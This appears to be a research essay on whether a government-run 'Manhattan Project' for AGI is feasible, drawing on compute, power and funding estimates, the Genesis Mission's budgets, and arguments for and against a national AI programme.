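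Martin and Halina gave five reasons in 2019 why the comparison fails. One was that the bomb was mostly an engineering problem by 1942, because physicists already understood nuclear fission, whereas nobody in 2019 understood the principles behind intelligence. Nobody fully understands them now, but this has mattered less than Martin and Halina expected, because developers can improve a model by training it on more data with more computing power, without a theory of why it can reason.

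Their point that AGI is a less clearly defined goal than the bomb has held up better. The bomb's builders had a precise problem, and after the first test in July 1945 they all knew they had solved it. Researchers still disagree about how to recognise AGI, and even about whether it already exists. Without an agreed test, Congress would not know when to stop paying for a government programme, and a contractor could declare success by choosing an easy definition.

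The Manhattan Project could also recruit an unusual concentration of experts. Many of Europe's best physicists had emigrated to the United States in the 1930s, and the war gave the government a reason to bring them together under military secrecy. AI researchers work for competing companies, which pay them very well. A peacetime government would have to match those salaries or compel researchers to move, and Martin and Halina doubted that it had the authority to compel them.

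Martin and Halina's argument about money is out of date. In 2019 they wrote that no AI project came close to the Manhattan Project's funding, and that government AI strategies ranged from millions of dollars to nearly $2 billion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly research budgets have since caught up, after adjusting for inflation. But Martin and Halina were right to doubt that a peacetime government would pay, since almost all of this money is private.

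The last difference was the level of fear. The bomb's builders believed they were racing Hitler, although the German project was nowhere near a working weapon. Martin and Halina thought worries about AI were not as strong. This difference has narrowed now that American officials often describe AI as a race with China, but fear has not led Congress to spend on a wartime scale.

Martin and Halina thought the electrical grid was a better comparison than the Manhattan Project. Private companies built it piece by piece, people argued over who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. AI has so far grown in much the same way.

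### How large a training run could the government pay for?

In July 2025 Berg and Ho calculated what would happen if the American government took charge of the country's AI chips and spent as large a share of GDP as NASA received at the peak of Apollo. They put that share at 0.8%, or $244 billion a year, and assumed three years of spending followed by a 100-day training run.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
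| Three years at $244 billion | $732 billion |
| After taking off 20% for costs other than hardware | $586 billion |
| Value at first-year prices, if chips improve 1.3-fold a year | $779 billion |
| Combined speed, at 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second |
| Output in 100 days, at 40% of full speed | 5.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| Output with faster, less precise arithmetic | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |

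At 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share, the budget and the result would both be half as large. If the chips last three years, a 100-day final run would use about 9% of their working life and cost about $67 billion. The government would still have to pay the other $665 billion, but it could then use the chips to run the finished AI.

Berg and Ho then checked whether anyone could supply so many chips. They extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies and estimated that the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They calculated that these could perform 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Under the table's assumptions about speed and precision, the figure is closer to 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup>, which is close to their overall estimate of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Their estimate is 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, and about 500 times that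 of the largest run known when they wrote.

The two methods give similar results because companies were already on course to spend about as much on chips as the imagined programme would, so the government would mostly be redirecting private investment.

### Would there be enough electricity?

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought this was manageable because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and building enough for the project would cost only about $8 billion. Large power stations have usually taken about five years to build, but the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The Manhattan Project had a similar power. The government could also take electricity from existing plants near two data centre sites, using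 about 2% of generating capacity in Texas and 6% in Pennsylvania.

The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho multiplied the chips' power use by 0.4 because they expected the chips to run at 40% of full speed. But a chip running at that speed can still draw most of its full power, since it spends much of the time moving data. Without that factor, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. At the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025, 27 million H100s would need 30 gigawatts. Even if newer chips halved this, the new gas plants of 2027 would not be enough. Spreading the work over several sites would make power easier to find, but sites far apart are harder to use for a single training run.

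### Two years of computing, about one year of progress

Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP about two years sooner than companies would. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead means a training run 16 times as large.

About half of the estimated lead comes from pooling chips alone. A single organisation with all the country's chips would have four or five times as many as the largest company, equivalent to about a year of growth. The rest depends on faster construction and on using a larger share of the chips for one run. For 100 days, those chips would be unavailable for serving customers or running experiments, which normally take most of a laboratory's research computing.

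A two-year lead in computing is also worth less than two years of progress. Methods improve about threefold a year whether or not the government steps in, so companies could later match the programme's results with less computing. If computing grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective computing grows 12-fold a year, and a 16-fold advantage lasts only about 13 months. The advantage would be even shorter if pooling the laboratories slowed the research that produces better methods.

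Nobody knows whether 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be enough for a human-level AI. If better methods cut the requirement threefold every year from 2020, Cotra's short-horizon estimate would fall to about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by 2027, which is within the project's reach. Her medium-horizon estimate would still be about 70 times what the project could supply.

Berg and Ho were not predicting or recommending a national project, and they gave several reasons for doubt. The most likely trigger might be a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips when the government wanted them. Such a large order could also push up chip prices. Developers normally increase the size of their training runs in stages, because problems appear at each new scale. GPT-4.5 was a much smaller step, but it still took longer and needed more staff than OpenAI expected.

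### What has happened since

Four cloud companies planned capital spending for 2026 of more than two and a half times the imagined budget of $244 billion, though some of it is unrelated to AI. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* calls the boom one of the largest investments in American history as a share of the economy, far larger than the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

The chips also seem to be arriving on schedule. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share implies that the world had the equivalent of 11 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that total doubles in 2026 and again in 2027, it will reach 45 to 68 million, so 27 million in the United States is still plausible.

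Single companies now plan sites as large as Berg and Ho's whole project. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Meta plans to give its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana 7.5 gigawatts of power and ten gas plants of its own. Hyperion is nowhere near that size yet, and the largest data centre operating in September 2026 had less than one gigawatt.

Training runs are much further behind. A $2 billion run, roughly the largest of 2026, would use around 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of Berg and Ho's target of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The country has the money and will probably have the chips, but no project to combine them is under way. With about a year left, it is very unlikely to reach the target by the end of 2027.

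### What the American government has done

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The Commission wanted Congress to offer AI, cloud and data centre companies multi-year contracts, and to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority for defence orders.

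The Commission did not name a sum. It defined AGI as systems that match people in every kind of thinking and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so a programme with that goal would have to continue well past the level of an ordinary person.

Congress did not set up the programme. A year later, the Commission's leading proposal was instead a new agency to combine export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Another recommendation, on the technology race with China, was classified.

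The same month, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but does not mention AGI (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy is to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, which researchers will use for problems such as fusion power and new materials. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, complained that people concentrate too much on the AI: "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

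The order came without a budget, and Scientific American pointed out that it followed large cuts to federal research. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, nevertheless called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to Gizmodo. The sums that followed are much smaller than the comparison with Apollo suggests, and some of them may overlap.

| Date | Amount | What it is |
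|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | First investments, including a science cloud and AI models |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Funding offered to research teams |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | White House request for AI supercomputers in 2027 |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $159 million | A further round of project awards |
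| November 2026 | $468 million | Senate committee's proposed ceiling for three Energy Department offices in 2027 |

The figures up to April come from FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, and the October awards from Graham (2026), *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. The $5 billion is the least informative figure because it is unclear how much of it is new money. Agencies will contribute datasets and research facilities as well as research awards, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

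Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. "We are limited by funding," Gil said. Lawmakers had not agreed on a final amount by late November. If they accept the Senate committee's ceiling, the three offices will have about 3% of the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending, adjusted for inflation, and about 2.5% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models.

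The Genesis Mission had chosen 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 70 organisations have joined its consortium, and teams have prepared hundreds of scientific datasets for AI.

Genesis may be replacing other research, though. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the White House also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The proposed cut is almost as large as the total the agencies have committed to Genesis. Gil denies that his own office is diverting research money to the mission.

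### Is China building one?

There is little public evidence that China has a crash programme for AGI. When the Commission called for an American one, The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the Commission wanted a militarised race based on "threadbare evidence".

China would also find such a programme harder to carry out. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission's 2026 report found that Chinese chipmakers still lag behind Nvidia and that the gap in computing power remains large, mainly because of American export controls. Chinese companies have got round some of the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. Chinese investment in software and information technology rose about 20% in a year, Apricitas reports, but from a much lower level than in the United States.

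A government might start a programme anyway. Levin and Maas expected that once a country believed it could reach AGI with a few years of heavy spending, it would assume its rivals could too, and would start first as a precaution. The Manhattan Project began partly for this reason.

In 2025, forecasters thought a government project on this scale was fairly likely, but that it would probably not produce the first AGI. Anthony (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* By about October 2025, the 89 participants had settled on November 2027. On a related question, they gave an 11% chance that the first AGI would come from a group working on a government project.

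### The case for a national project

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known argument that the government will take over AI development. He projected how large the biggest cluster of chips for training a single model would become if existing trends continued.

| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions of dollars | 1 gigawatt |
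| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions of dollars | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | about 100 million | more than $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

His forecasts for 2026 were very good. By September, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had almost as many chips and as much power as he had predicted. He also expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI that year, and the four largest cloud companies alone planned to spend more than that.

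Aschenbrenner thought companies would be willing to pay, and that their main difficulty would be finding power, land, building permits and construction capacity. A government can help with all of these more easily than a company can. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity, and he suggested that building it might take a national consortium. He expected the core research team of a few hundred people to move to a secure site by about 2027 or 2028.

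But he also thought that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster was for machines far beyond human level, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected. By his figures, companies could probably build a human-level AI without a government programme. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about the growth and military importance of AI believable, but argues that they don't make a government takeover inevitable. Meta's gas plants are some evidence for that view, because they show a company solving its own power problem.

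The better argument for a national project is that it would end the duplication among the leading laboratories. Whether this would save time depends on how well the government chose what to work on. Competing laboratories already try several methods at once without anyone planning it, as Groves did deliberately. A national project could keep rival teams and let them share results, but it would have to divide its chips among them and would lose part of the advantage of pooling them.

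### The case against it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that other countries would not let the project finish. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the American desert, with the stated aim of building an AI far more capable than people. The compound would be easy to spot by satellite. China would expect to lose its security if the project succeeded, and perhaps also if the Americans lost control of the AI, so it would have a strong reason to interfere. It could start with secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre.

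An attack that spoiled a training run could waste months of work, and a project that expected attacks would have to pay for guards, spare sites and much stricter computer security. Companies face this danger too, because their data centres are just as visible from space. But Hendrycks and colleagues believe that an open attempt at a monopoly would provoke a much stronger reaction than commercial competition does.

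Levin and Maas suggested a less conspicuous design, in which the government secretly supports private companies and spreads the work over many places. That would make the project harder to find and destroy, but it would give up some of the benefit of putting all the chips in one place. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would also be hard to keep secret.

Staffing would be a problem too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large fraction of the top AI researchers are Chinese nationals. Excluding them for security reasons would deprive the project of people it needed, but admitting them would make it harder to keep its methods from Beijing. The Manhattan Project faced a milder version of this choice with its European scientists, because many of them had fled the government it was racing against.
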